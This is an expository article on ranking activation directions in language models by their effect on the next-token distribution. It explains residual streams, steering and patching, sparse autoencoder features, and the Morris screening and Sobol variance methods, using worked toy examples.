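# Which activation directions most shape a language model's output distribution

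## What does it mean for an activation direction to shape the output?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Each layer of the network computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, which can be treated as vectors. To test how much a direction shapes the output, researchers add a small vector in that direction to the activations, run the remaining layers, and compare the new probabilities with the old. Some additions leave the probabilities almost unchanged, while others of the same length change the model's answer. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs, want to know which directions have the largest effect, because those are candidates for the variables the model computes with. Knowing this is also useful for steering or monitoring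 a model, which requires picking a few directions out of a space with thousands of dimensions.

Engineers use *sensitivity analysis* to rank a simulation's inputs by how much each one changes the result. Two standard methods are Morris screening and Sobol indices. To judge whether these methods can also rank directions inside a language model, we first need to define what it means for a direction to change the model's output.

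### The residual stream and the next-token distribution

Most of the relevant experiments push one particular vector. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every token position has a running vector called the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the token's embedding (its starting vector) and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from this vector through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer $\ell$ as

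$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}},$$

where the two added terms come from the layer's two sub-modules: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. After the last layer $L$ the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$. This gives one score per token in the vocabulary, the token's *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

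$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L)).$$

Together, these probabilities are the *output distribution*. A change made at an early layer stays in the sum to the end, but later layers also take it as input, and their outputs may amplify or cancel it. So the unembedding matrix alone is not enough to determine how much an early change will affect the output distribution.

The residual stream has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The individual entries aren't special because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. It therefore makes more sense to study directions than individual entries. An *activation direction* is a unit vector $d$ in the activation space of one layer, and the dot product $d \cdot x$ measures how much of that direction an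 activation $x$ contains.

For a concrete case, take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", an example from Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model gives "Rome" a probability of 70%, "Paris" 1%, and all other tokens together 29%. A push then adds 2 to the logits of both "Rome" and "Paris" and leaves the rest alone. "Rome" rises to about 93%, "Paris" to 1.3%, and the other tokens shrink to about 5%. The usual summary of such a change is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the original distribution $p_0$ and the changed one $p_1$,

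$$\text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_1) = \sum_v p_0(v)\,\ln\frac{p_0(v)}{p_1(v)},$$

with the sum running over every token $v$. Here it comes to 0.29 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it takes no account of whether the change made the answer better or worse.

### Three interventions

The simplest intervention adds a multiple of a direction $d$ to an activation $x$, giving $x + \alpha d$. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, did this at a middle layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model. They increased the length of the added vector, $\alpha$, from 0 to 101 and recorded the KL divergence at each length. For comparison, the average distance between two activations from real text at that layer is 81.59.

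A second intervention removes the activation's component along $d$. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) calls this directional ablation and gives the formula $x - d\,d^\top x$. This sets the component to zero, which may not be a neutral value. If the component is normally about 40, for example, zero is extreme. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it slightly more principled to replace the component with its average over a dataset.

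Activation patching instead replaces an activation with its value from another prompt. For example, we can save the activation $x'$ from "The Louvre is in" and use it to overwrite the corresponding activation in the Colosseum prompt. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", the overwritten part carried information about the landmark. Both prompts have the same grammar and are followed by a place name, so the swap preserves that shared information, while zeroing would not. Experimenters often swap a layer's whole output, but they can also swap only the component along a single direction, as in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). The new activation is then $x + (d\cdot x' - d\cdot x)\,d$.

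Pushes, removals and swaps all move the activation along the same line, and they differ only in how far. The experimenter chooses the distance in a push. In a removal, the distance is however much of the direction the activation already contained, and in a swap it is the gap between the two prompts along that direction. The effect of a removal or a swap therefore depends on both how far the activation moves and how strongly the output responds per unit of movement. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of how models choose between equally valid numbers, found a large movement along a direction to which the output was insensitive. In models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, changing an earlier value in the text shifted a neuron's activation by 4.9 and 7.2 units, but the neuron's local effect was only about one percent of the output difference that the earlier value made.

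### Features, decoder directions and labels

A space with thousands of dimensions contains far more directions than anyone can test, so a ranking needs a list of candidates. The most popular source is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the decomposition as

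$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a unit vector, and most of the numbers $f_i(x)$ are zero for any given $x$. One half of the network, the encoder, computes the $f_i$; the other half, the decoder, stores the $d_i$ and adds them up. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many entries at once. From a layer with 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues learned dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries.

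Each entry is an *SAE feature*, and people use the word "feature" loosely for three things. The feature's *activation* $f_i(x)$ is a number that measures how strongly the feature is present at each token. Its *decoder direction* $d_i$ is the fixed vector that the feature adds to the model's activation vector when it is on. Its *label* is a short description, such as "the colour green", which a person or another language model usually writes after looking at the texts where the feature's activation is highest.

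One can push activations only along a feature's decoder direction. This works even when the feature is off, as Lee and Heimersheim showed by choosing features that were inactive in the text. The feature's label describes what activates it, which the encoder determines. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) separately identifies the input tokens that tend to activate a feature and the output tokens that its decoder direction promotes, and these need not match. Training also does not force a frequently active feature to be influential, since, as Bricken and colleagues note, their method does not use a direction's effect on the model's output.

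*Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) gives an example using features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. When the model is asked "What is the color of grass?", it answers "Green", and two similar features are active. Both fire on texts about green and directly promote green-related tokens. Inhibiting the first changes the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the second leaves it unchanged. When the question is "What is the hex value of green?", inhibiting the second feature changes the answer from the code for green to the code for blue. The label "green" would fit both features, so it would not be enough to predict which one to inhibit for which question.

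The gap between detecting and causing also appears outside SAEs. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions by how well they detect a concept (truthfulness or sentiment) and how well pushing activations along them changes the model's behaviour. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the plain difference between the two classes' average activations than the best detector was.

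### Four choices that fix what "influential" means

One activation direction is more influential than another only relative to a specific intervention, intervention size, set of prompts and measure of output. Changing any one of these can reverse the order.

The size of a push causes the most trouble, because activation spaces share no natural unit of length. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) measured the average length of the residual-stream vector in three small models. It was about 1,577 for a Qwen model, 772 for a Gemma and 35 for a Llama, so they pushed by up to 1,000, 400 and 10 respectively. In the models that Sadeghi and Becker studied, the average variance per dimension within a class of texts was about 0.01 in the Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in the Gemma. A push of length 1 is therefore about ten standard deviations along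 a typical dimension of that Llama, but about a seventieth of one in that Gemma.

Scales also differ inside a single model. *COMPASS* (2026), which looks for the attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) that matter for reasoning, notes that one fixed shift is not comparable across heads, and it scales each shift by a standard deviation. Sadeghi and Becker instead scale by the length of the activation. Only scaling by standard deviation can change how directions rank at a given activation, because the standard deviation differs from direction to direction while the activation's length is the same for all of them.

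Suppose moving an activation one unit along direction A changes some logit by 2, and activations on ordinary text have a standard deviation of 0.1 along A. Moving one unit along direction B changes the same logit by only 0.5, but activations have a standard deviation of 2 along B.

| | Logit change per unit | Standard deviation | Logit change per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction A | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
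| Direction B | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |

Moving one unit along A changes the logit by 2, compared with 0.5 for B, but moving one standard deviation changes it by 0.2 for A and 1.0 for B. The per-unit figure suits someone who plans to add vectors of a fixed length to the model and wants the most effect for that length, though one unit along A is ten standard deviations, a value that real text would hardly ever produce. The per-standard-deviation figure suits someone who wants to know which direction accounts for more of the logit's variation on ordinary text. If the two vary independently, B contributes 25 times as much variance as A.

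The example assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the push, but in real models it may not. Small pushes can fall within an *activation plateau*, a region around a real activation where the output barely changes. Larger pushes can change the kind of effect as well as its strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen pushed the Qwen model along a feature labelled as an AI's disclaimer about itself. Without a push, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained the disclaimer. At a push of 500, a contemplative, philosophical voice took its place, though only a minority of those samples were fully coherent. At 1,000, the disclaimer was gone entirely.

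The choice of prompts matters because, as the two green features show, a feature can determine the answer to one question and do nothing for another. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which the same steering push had the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs. Averaging over many texts gives a single number, as when Lee and Heimersheim took the mean KL divergence over about 2 million tokens of web text, but it favours directions that have a small effect everywhere. A direction that changes the output by 1 nat on one token in a thousand, and not at all elsewhere, averages 0.001 nats, so it would rank below a direction that changes the output by 0.01 nats on every token.

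The choice of output measure can reverse which of two pushes ranks as larger. KL divergence covers all tokens at once. The main alternative is a *logit margin*, the difference between two chosen logits, such as "Rome" minus "Paris". The earlier push, which raised both logits by 2, had a KL divergence of 0.29 nats but left this margin unchanged. A push that lowers only the "Paris" logit by 2 raises the margin by 2, but its KL divergence is about 0.011 nats because "Paris" had just 1% of the probability to begin with.

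Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference for questions about a specific task and consider KL divergence a good metric for the whole output. They are warier of raw probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, swapped activations in GPT-2 XL to find where the model recalls facts. The ratio they used to measure how strongly the last token of the subject's name stood out was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. Sadeghi and Becker push each direction until it causes the same small KL divergence on neutral text, then compare the effects on the concept. Directions matched this way still differ in how well they steer.

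Once the four choices are fixed, there are three competing ways to rank directions. A *sensitivity ranking* sorts candidate directions by how much the output changes when the activation is perturbed along each one. An *SAE ranking* picks features from the dictionary by how strongly they activate or by what their labels describe, without measuring their effect on the output. A *random ranking* draws directions at random, either uniformly or to match the spread of real activations, and is the baseline that the other two must outperform.

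## How do the Morris and Sobol methods rank the inputs of a model?

The simplest kind of sensitivity analysis, called *local*, takes the derivative of a simulation's output with respect to each input at one chosen setting. *Global* sensitivity analysis varies the inputs over their whole ranges and averages the effects. A small made-up model shows why the two can disagree:

$$Y = 2a + b + 3cd,$$

where $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are independent random numbers, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At the centre, where all four inputs are 0, the derivative is 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. For $c$ it is $3d$, which is 0 there, and the same goes for $d$. A local analysis at the centre would therefore discard $c$ and $d$. But the three terms have variances of 4, 1 and 9, so the product $3cd$ accounts for 9 of the 14 units of variance in $Y$. Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues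 (2026), in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, add that a zero derivative at a single point can't tell a minimum from an inflection point, even with only one input.

### Morris screening

Max Morris published his method in 1991 in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*. He designed it for models that are too complicated to analyse on paper and have a moderate to large number of inputs. It doesn't require that only a few inputs matter, that the output always moves in the same direction as an input increases, or that a simple polynomial approximates the model.

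The method changes one input at a time, from many different starting points. Each pass through the inputs is a *trajectory*. The analyst picks a random starting point and runs the model, then moves one input by a step $\Delta$ and runs it again. That input stays at its new value while the next one moves, and so on in random order until every input has moved once. Each move gives one *elementary effect*, the change in output divided by the step:

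$$EE_i(x) = \frac{f(x + \Delta e_i) - f(x)}{\Delta},$$

where $e_i$ is a vector with 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. Here is a trajectory for the four-input model, with a step of 1 and the order $c$, $a$, $d$, $b$:

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | $Y$ | Elementary effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | |
| Move $c$ | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | −1 | −3.5 | −3 |
| Move $a$ | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | 2 |
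| Move $d$ | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Move $b$ | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

On every trajectory, the effect of $a$ is 2 and the effect of $b$ is 1. The effect of $c$ is three times the value $d$ has when $c$ changes, so it is −3 here and would be +3 on a trajectory where $d$ is 1 at that step.

Morris summarised each input's effects by their mean, $\mu$, and their standard deviation, $\sigma$. For $c$, the positive and negative effects cancel, so $\mu$ is 0 even though $\sigma$ is 3. An analyst who sorted by $\mu$ alone would put $c$ and $d$ last. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, fixed this by averaging the absolute values of the effects, a measure they call $\mu^*$. For $c$ it is

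$$\mu^*_c = 3\,\mathbb{E}|d| = 3\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 2.39,$$

and $d$ has the same value. The ranking by $\mu^*$ is then $c$ and $d$ at 2.39, $a$ at 2 and $b$ at 1. Taking absolute values loses the sign of the effect, but comparing the two means recovers some of it: if $\mu$ and $\mu^*$ are both high, the input pushes the output in a consistent direction.

Campolongo and colleagues tried both measures on a standard 12-input test function that falls and then rises in each input. Because of cancellation, $\mu$ was zero for most of the inputs, including some important ones, while $\mu^*$ separated them well. They also spread the trajectories more evenly by generating 500 to 1,000 candidates and keeping a small set, for example 10, that lie as far apart as possible.

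The spread $\sigma$ is harder to interpret than the mean. If it is zero for a fixed step, the input has the same effect everywhere, so the output is linear in that input and the input doesn't interact with any other. A large $\sigma$ can come from an interaction, as it does for $c$, or from curvature. Suppose we replace $3cd$ with $1.5c^2$. The elementary effect of $c$ becomes $3c + 1.5\Delta$, which again has a standard deviation of 3. With a very small step, $\mu$ and $\mu^*$ are also still 0 and 2.39. All three Morris measures for $c$ are then the same in both models, although $c$ affects the output only through its interaction with $d$ in the first model and has no interactions in the second.

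The individual elementary effects can separate the two cases. Sun, Santner and Dean (2013), in *One-at-a-Time Designs for Estimating Elementary Effects of Simulator Experiments*, plotted the effects of each input against the values of every input. In their six-input test function, one input entered through a square and two others through a product, and all three had a nonzero $\sigma$. In the plots, the effects of the squared input varied with its own value, and the effects of each multiplied input varied with the value of the other. In the four-input model, a plot of the effects of $c$ against $d$ would be a straight line with slope 3. These plots need enough points to show a pattern. Sun and colleagues used 15 starting points for the six-input function, and found the plots less informative in a 20-input example with only four starting points.

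### Sobol indices

Morris screening gives a rank order, but it doesn't tell us how much of the output's variation each input is responsible for. Ilya Sobol′ built his method around that question. Sobol' (1990), in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, proved that a function of several inputs splits into terms that involve one input each, terms that involve two, and so on:

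$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots$$

The constant $f_0$ is the average output. The term $f_i(x_i)$ is the output averaged over all the other inputs with input $i$ fixed at $x_i$, minus $f_0$. The term $f_{ij}$ is the average with inputs $i$ and $j$ both fixed, minus $f_0$ and the two single-input terms, which leaves the part of the joint effect that isn't the sum of the separate effects. When the inputs are independent, these terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. In the four-input model, the nonzero terms are the same as those in the formula, $2a$, $b$ and $3cd$, and their variances are 4, 1 and 9.

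The *first-order index* of an input is the share of variance that comes from its single-input term:

$$S_i = \frac{\text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i])}{\text{Var}(Y)}.$$

This index equals 4/14 for $a$ and 1/14 for $b$. It is 0 for $c$, because the output averages to 0 over $d$ whatever value we fix $c$ at. The index is also the fraction by which we should expect the output's variance to fall when we learn the input's true value, so we should expect no reduction from learning $c$ alone.

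Toshimitsu Homma and Andrea Saltelli introduced the *total index* in 1996 to include the interactions. It adds up the variances of all the terms that contain the input, which is equivalent to

$$T_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})]}{\text{Var}(Y)},$$

where $X_{\sim i}$ stands for all the inputs except $i$. In words, we hold the other inputs fixed, measure how much the output still varies, and average over the values where we could have held them. With $a$, $b$ and $d$ fixed, varying $c$ produces a variance of $9d^2$. The average of $d^2$ is 1, so the total index of $c$ is 9/14, and so is that of $d$. The total indices of $a$ and $b$ equal their first-order indices, since neither interacts with anything. The four total indices sum to 23/14, because the shared term counts once for $c$ and once for $d$.

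The choice of index for ranking inputs depends on how much of the variance comes from interactions. Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, warns that first-order indices are not enough when their sum is much less than 1. In his example, the inputs are the amounts of two chemical elements. Each may have a small first-order index while their interaction is large, if the output depends mainly on chemicals that contain both elements. In the four-input model, the first-order indices sum to 5/14, so they don't account for almost two thirds of the variance.

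The same paper bounds the error caused by fixing an input at a constant value. This mean squared error, as a share of the output's variance, is at least the input's total index. If the value is chosen at random, the error is also less than three times the total index with probability at least one half. Fixing $b$ at 0 gives an error of 1/14. Fixing $c$ at 0 removes the whole product and gives an error of 9/14, even though the first-order index of $c$ is 0. An analyst therefore needs the total index to decide which inputs can safely be ignored.

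### Estimating the indices from samples

For a real simulation there is no formula to integrate, so analysts estimate the indices by sampling. Vannucci (2026), in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, sets out a design that Saltelli and colleagues published in 2010. It starts from two independent tables of random inputs, $A$ and $B$, with $N$ rows each and one column per input. For each input $i$, the analyst builds a third table, $A_B^{(i)}$, by copying $A$ and replacing column $i$ with the same column of $B$. After running the model on every row of every table, the analyst estimates the total index as

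$$T_i \approx \frac{1}{\text{Var}(Y)}\cdot\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{v=1}^{N}\left[f(A)_v - f(A_B^{(i)})_v\right]^2.$$

This is the *Jansen estimator*. Sobol′ traces versions of it to a 1994 paper by Jansen, Rossing and Daamen and to a 1982 paper by Šaltenis and Dzemyda.

A row of $A$ with $a = 0.5$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$ and $d = 2$ gives $Y = 6$. If the same row of $B$ has $c = -0.5$, swapping in that value gives $Y = -3$. The difference is 9, and half its square is 40.5. In a row where $d$ is 0.1, the same swap changes $Y$ by only 0.45, and half the square is 0.10. The two runs in each pair share every input except $c$, so they are two independent draws from the distribution of $Y$ with the other inputs held fixed. The expected squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance, which is why the formula divides by 2. Over many rows, the average of these halved squares approaches 9, the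 part of the variance of $Y$ that involves $c$.

The first-order estimate compares $A_B^{(i)}$ with $B$ instead, since those tables have only column $i$ in common:

$$S_i \approx 1 - \frac{1}{\text{Var}(Y)}\cdot\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{v=1}^{N}\left[f(B)_v - f(A_B^{(i)})_v\right]^2.$$

For $a$, half the mean squared difference approaches 10, which leaves 4 of the 14 units of variance. For $c$, it approaches the full 14, as it would if the two runs shared no input values.

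An older estimator averages the products of paired outputs instead of their squared differences. Sobol′ proved that squared differences never give a noisier estimate of the total index than products do. For the first-order index the result is reversed, so he suggests that it may be better to use products for the first-order index and squared differences for the total. Inputs that act through interactions tend to be harder to measure. With 1,000 rows, the Jansen estimate of the variance involving $c$ has a standard error of about 0.8, or 9% of its true value of 9. For $a$, the standard error is about 0.18, or 4.5% of the true value of 4.

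Sobol sampling is close to Morris screening. One row of $A$ and its altered copies form a star, with the row at the center and one step away from it along each input. *From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis. A unified approach* calls this a radial design and uses it to connect elementary effects with the total index. Both methods use the same kind of runs, but for $p$ inputs, a full set of Sobol indices needs $N(p+2)$ runs and Morris needs $r(p+1)$ for $r$ trajectories, where $N$ is usually much larger than $r$. The methods differ mainly in how they summarize the changes in output. Morris divides each change by the step and averages the absolute values, while the Jansen estimator squares the changes without dividing by the step.

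Squaring gives more weight to rare, large effects, so the total index and $\mu^*$ can rank inputs differently. If the coefficient of $a$ were 2.5 instead of 2, $\mu^*$ would rank $a$ above $c$ (2.5 against 2.39). The total index would still rank $c$ first, because the variances involving them would be 9 for $c$ and 6.25 for $a$. Campolongo and colleagues saw a similar swap when they applied $\mu^*$ to groups of inputs. Three groups with total indices of 0.436, 0.393 and 0.429 had $\mu^*$ values of 8.1, 7.1 and 6.4, which reversed the order of the second and third groups. The groups were almost equally important, and $\mu^*$ still showed that all three mattered.

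### Mean squared gradients

When a model can supply its own derivatives, an analyst can replace the finite steps with gradients. Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, study the average of the squared derivative over the input distribution:

$$\nu_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right].$$

This is what Morris screening would measure with infinitely small steps and squares in place of absolute values. In the four-input model the derivatives are 2, 1, $3d$ and $3c$, so the mean squared gradients are 4, 1, 9 and 9. Those are also the variances involving each input:

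| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris mean $\mu$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Morris absolute mean $\mu^*$ | 2 | 1 | 2.39 | 2.39 |
| Morris spread $\sigma$ | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| First-order index | 4/14 | 1/14 | 0 | 0 |
| Total index | 4/14 | 1/14 | 9/14 | 9/14 |
| Mean squared gradient | 4 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

In general, the mean squared gradient only gives an upper bound on the total index:

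$$T_i \le C_i\,\frac{\nu_i}{\text{Var}(Y)},$$

where the constant $C_i$ depends on the distribution of input $i$. For a normal distribution it is the variance of the input, and for a uniform distribution on an interval of length $L$ it is $L^2/\pi^2$.

The proof uses the *Poincaré inequality*, which says that the variance of a function of one variable is at most a constant $C$ times its mean squared slope. With every input except $x_i$ held fixed, subtracting the average output over $x_i$ leaves a function of $x_i$ with mean zero and the same derivative as the full model. The inequality bounds this function's variance, and averaging that variance over the other inputs gives the numerator of the total index. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (Roustant, Barthe and Iooss, 2016) describes how engineers use the result. If the bound for an input is below, say, 5%, they can treat the input as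 uninfluential without computing its Sobol index.

For normal inputs, the bound is exact when the output is linear in the input for any fixed values of the others. This holds for all four inputs in the example, including $c$, because $3cd$ is linear in $c$ once $d$ is fixed. If $1.5c^2$ replaced $3cd$, the mean squared gradient of $c$ would still be 9, but the variance would be 4.5, so the bound would be twice the true value. Small, rapid oscillations loosen the bound much more. Adding $0.1\sin(100b)$ to $Y$ would add only 0.005 to the variance, but it would raise the mean squared gradient of $b$ from 1 to about 51 and move $b$ from last place to first in a ranking by gradients.

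Lamboni and colleagues found both good and bad cases in a test function with 20 inputs:

| Input | Total index | Upper bound from gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 0.165 | 7.981 |
| 5 | 0.055 | 1.526 |
| 9 | 0.192 | 0.230 |
| 14 | 0.003 | 0.014 |

A total index can't exceed 1, so the bounds for inputs 3 and 5 are uninformative. Sorting by the bound would also place input 5 far above input 9, even though input 9's total index is more than three times as large. But the bound was correct in showing that input 14 is unimportant. A low bound is therefore good evidence that an input can be ignored, but a high bound may only mean that the output changes steeply with that input in some places.

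The constant $C_i$ also adjusts for differences in scale between inputs. For the activation directions A and B in the earlier example, the mean squared gradients are 4 and 0.25, so A ranks higher. If activations along both are normally distributed, multiplying by their variances of 0.01 and 4 gives 0.04 and 1, so B ranks higher.

Less obvious changes of scale can distort gradient-based measures more. Roustant and colleagues take the sum of two independent standard normal inputs, for which each input's gradient bound and total index are both 1/2. They then rewrite the model so that each input is a percentile, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The total indices don't change, but the mean squared gradients become infinite, because near the ends of the scale a tiny change in percentile is a huge change in the original input.

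One remedy is to weight the squared derivative by a function of the input. If the model is linear in an input that is uniform between 0 and 1, the weight $(1 - 3x + 3x^2)/6$ gives the variance exactly. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) extends the bound to general weights, provided the input's distribution satisfies the matching weighted Poincaré inequality.

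For some distributions, no constant works. Roustant and colleagues give the example of an input that always lies between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. Suppose the output is 0 on the lower interval and 1 on the upper one. The derivative is zero at every value the input can take, yet the input fully determines the output. Morris steps long enough to cross the gap would detect this effect, and so would Sobol's swaps.

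Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a Comparative Case Study*, ran all three families of methods on a small neural network that they had trained to recognise handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. They treated the 784 pixels of an image as inputs and measured how well the digits could be classified from only the pixels that each method ranked highest. Morris screening did best with the top 84 pixels, and the total Sobol index also did well, while mean squared gradients gave inconsistent results. With the top 684 pixels, the choice of method hardly mattered. This is weak evidence about language models, because it comes from a single small classifier whose inputs are pixels rather than internal activations. But it shows that the methods can disagree most about the top of the ranking, which is the part that someone choosing a few directions would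 use.

### Independent inputs, a chosen distribution and a single output

Neighbouring pixels in a picture of a digit tend to be dark or light together, whereas the Sobol decomposition assumes that inputs vary independently. To see what goes wrong without independence, give $a$ and $b$ a correlation of 0.9 and leave the rest of the four-input model alone. The variance of $Y$ rises to 17.6. Learning $a$ now also tells us most of what there is to know about $b$, and vice versa, so the formulas give:

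| | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| $b$ | 0.45 | 0.01 |

With independent inputs, a total index can never be smaller than the first-order index. Here the total index of $a$ is less than a tenth of its first-order index, because $a$ adds little once we know $b$. The two first-order indices and the 0.51 from $3cd$ also sum to 1.43 rather than 1. Both formulas still measure something, but neither divides the variance among the inputs.

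Correlated inputs also cause a problem for the sampling design. Combining $a$ from one table with $b$ from another breaks their correlation, so the analyst may run the model at $a = 2$, $b = -2$, a combination that would practically never occur. The estimates then describe a model with independent inputs, and the output gives no sign of this. Activations along different directions in a language model can also be correlated.

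Even with independent inputs, the ranking depends on the distribution the analyst chooses for them. If $a$ had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, its total index would be 16/26 and that of $c$ would be 9/26, so $a$ would rank first. Changing an input's mean can matter just as much. If $c$ had a mean of 1 instead of 0, the product would behave like $3d$ plus an interaction. The first-order index of $d$ would rise from 0 to 9/23, and its total index would be 18/23, twice that of $c$. Whether an effect counts as an interaction therefore depends partly on where the inputs are centred.

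Sun and colleagues found that the ranges chosen for the inputs changed the results of a Morris analysis of a 20-input function. When they confined one input to a narrow interval where the output changes steeply, its effects became larger and more variable. When they confined another to the flatter part of its range, it became less influential. If the analyst has to guess an input's realistic range, the ranking may mostly reflect that guess.

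Finally, both methods need the output to be a single number. For a simulation that produces a curve over time, Barbedienne and colleagues suggest analysing its maximum, minimum or average, though this loses the shape of the curve. For a next-token distribution, the number could be a logit margin or a KL divergence, and different choices can give different rankings. Campolongo and colleagues had this problem with a chemistry model of dimethylsulphide, a gas that ocean plankton give off, which had 56 uncertain inputs and five outputs. Rain intensity ranked first or second for every output, but much of the remaining order varied between outputs. They combined the five rankings into one and set aside the bottom 14 inputs. In a Sobol analysis, those 14 as a group accounted for less than 1% of the variance of each output.

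## Can these methods be applied to activation directions?

In principle, an experimenter can write the activation at one layer and token position as a list of coordinates, treat each coordinate as an input that can be set to any value, and treat the remaining layers as the simulation. But no published study appears to apply Morris screening or Sobol indices to individual residual-stream directions in a model that generates text. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) is the closest work in such a model, but it scores whole attention and feed-forward layers. *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) is the closest work on individual directions in a language model, but it uses a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

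Both had to work around assumptions that fit simulations better than neural networks. A simulation has named inputs, while activations require a choice of axes. Activation coordinates also depend on one another, resampling them can create activations that no text would produce, and the model's output is a distribution instead of a number.

### Choosing the axes

The residual stream has no preferred axes, so someone has to pick them, and the choice can change the ranking completely. In the four-input model $Y = 2a + b + 3cd$, we can keep the function and the distribution of its inputs but describe the same points in rotated coordinates:

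$$s = \frac{2a+b}{\sqrt5},\quad t = \frac{a-2b}{\sqrt5},\quad u = \frac{c+d}{\sqrt2},\quad v = \frac{c-d}{\sqrt2}.$$

The new coordinates are also independent and standard normal, and the function becomes $Y = \sqrt5\,s + 1.5u^2 - 1.5v^2$.

| Original | First-order | Total | Rotated | First-order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 4/14 | 4/14 | $s$ | 5/14 | 5/14 |
| $b$ | 1/14 | 1/14 | $t$ | 0 | 0 |
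| $c$ | 0 | 9/14 | $u$ | 4.5/14 | 4.5/14 |
| $d$ | 0 | 9/14 | $v$ | 4.5/14 | 4.5/14 |

The rotated function has no interactions, and $s$ ranks first instead of $c$ and $d$. Ranking $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ could never have turned up $s$, because Morris and Sobol only score the directions they are given. (Gradient methods can construct new directions, as the eigenvectors of a matrix.)

Feed-forward layers do have natural axes, their neurons, because each neuron applies its nonlinear function separately. Each neuron also writes to the residual stream along a fixed direction, so ranking the neurons also ranks these directions. *MS-BACO* (2018) computed variance-based total effects for every hidden neuron, but in a small classifier rather than a language model.

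Statistical methods give other bases. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose coordinates are as close to independent as possible. *ICA Lens* (2026) fits ICA to every residual-stream layer, using a million activations per model. SAE decoder directions are another option.

The original axes of the residual stream look like a poor choice of directions. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) made GPT-2 XL talk about weddings by adding a vector with 1,600 entries. For one prompt, adding only the first 1,120 entries produced more wedding talk than adding all 1,600. This is less surprising than the paper suggests, because if the entries are of similar size, a vector that loses 30% of them still has a cosine of $\sqrt{0.7}$, about 0.84, with the original.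 The result is therefore consistent with a wedding direction spread over most of the axes.

When the directions aren't perpendicular, as with SAE features and ICA components, a direction's coordinate also depends on the other directions in the dictionary. For example, the point (1, 1) contains one unit of (1, 0) when written in terms of (1, 0) and (0, 1), but none when written in terms of (1, 0) and (1, 1). The same direction can therefore have a different range and Sobol index in two dictionaries.

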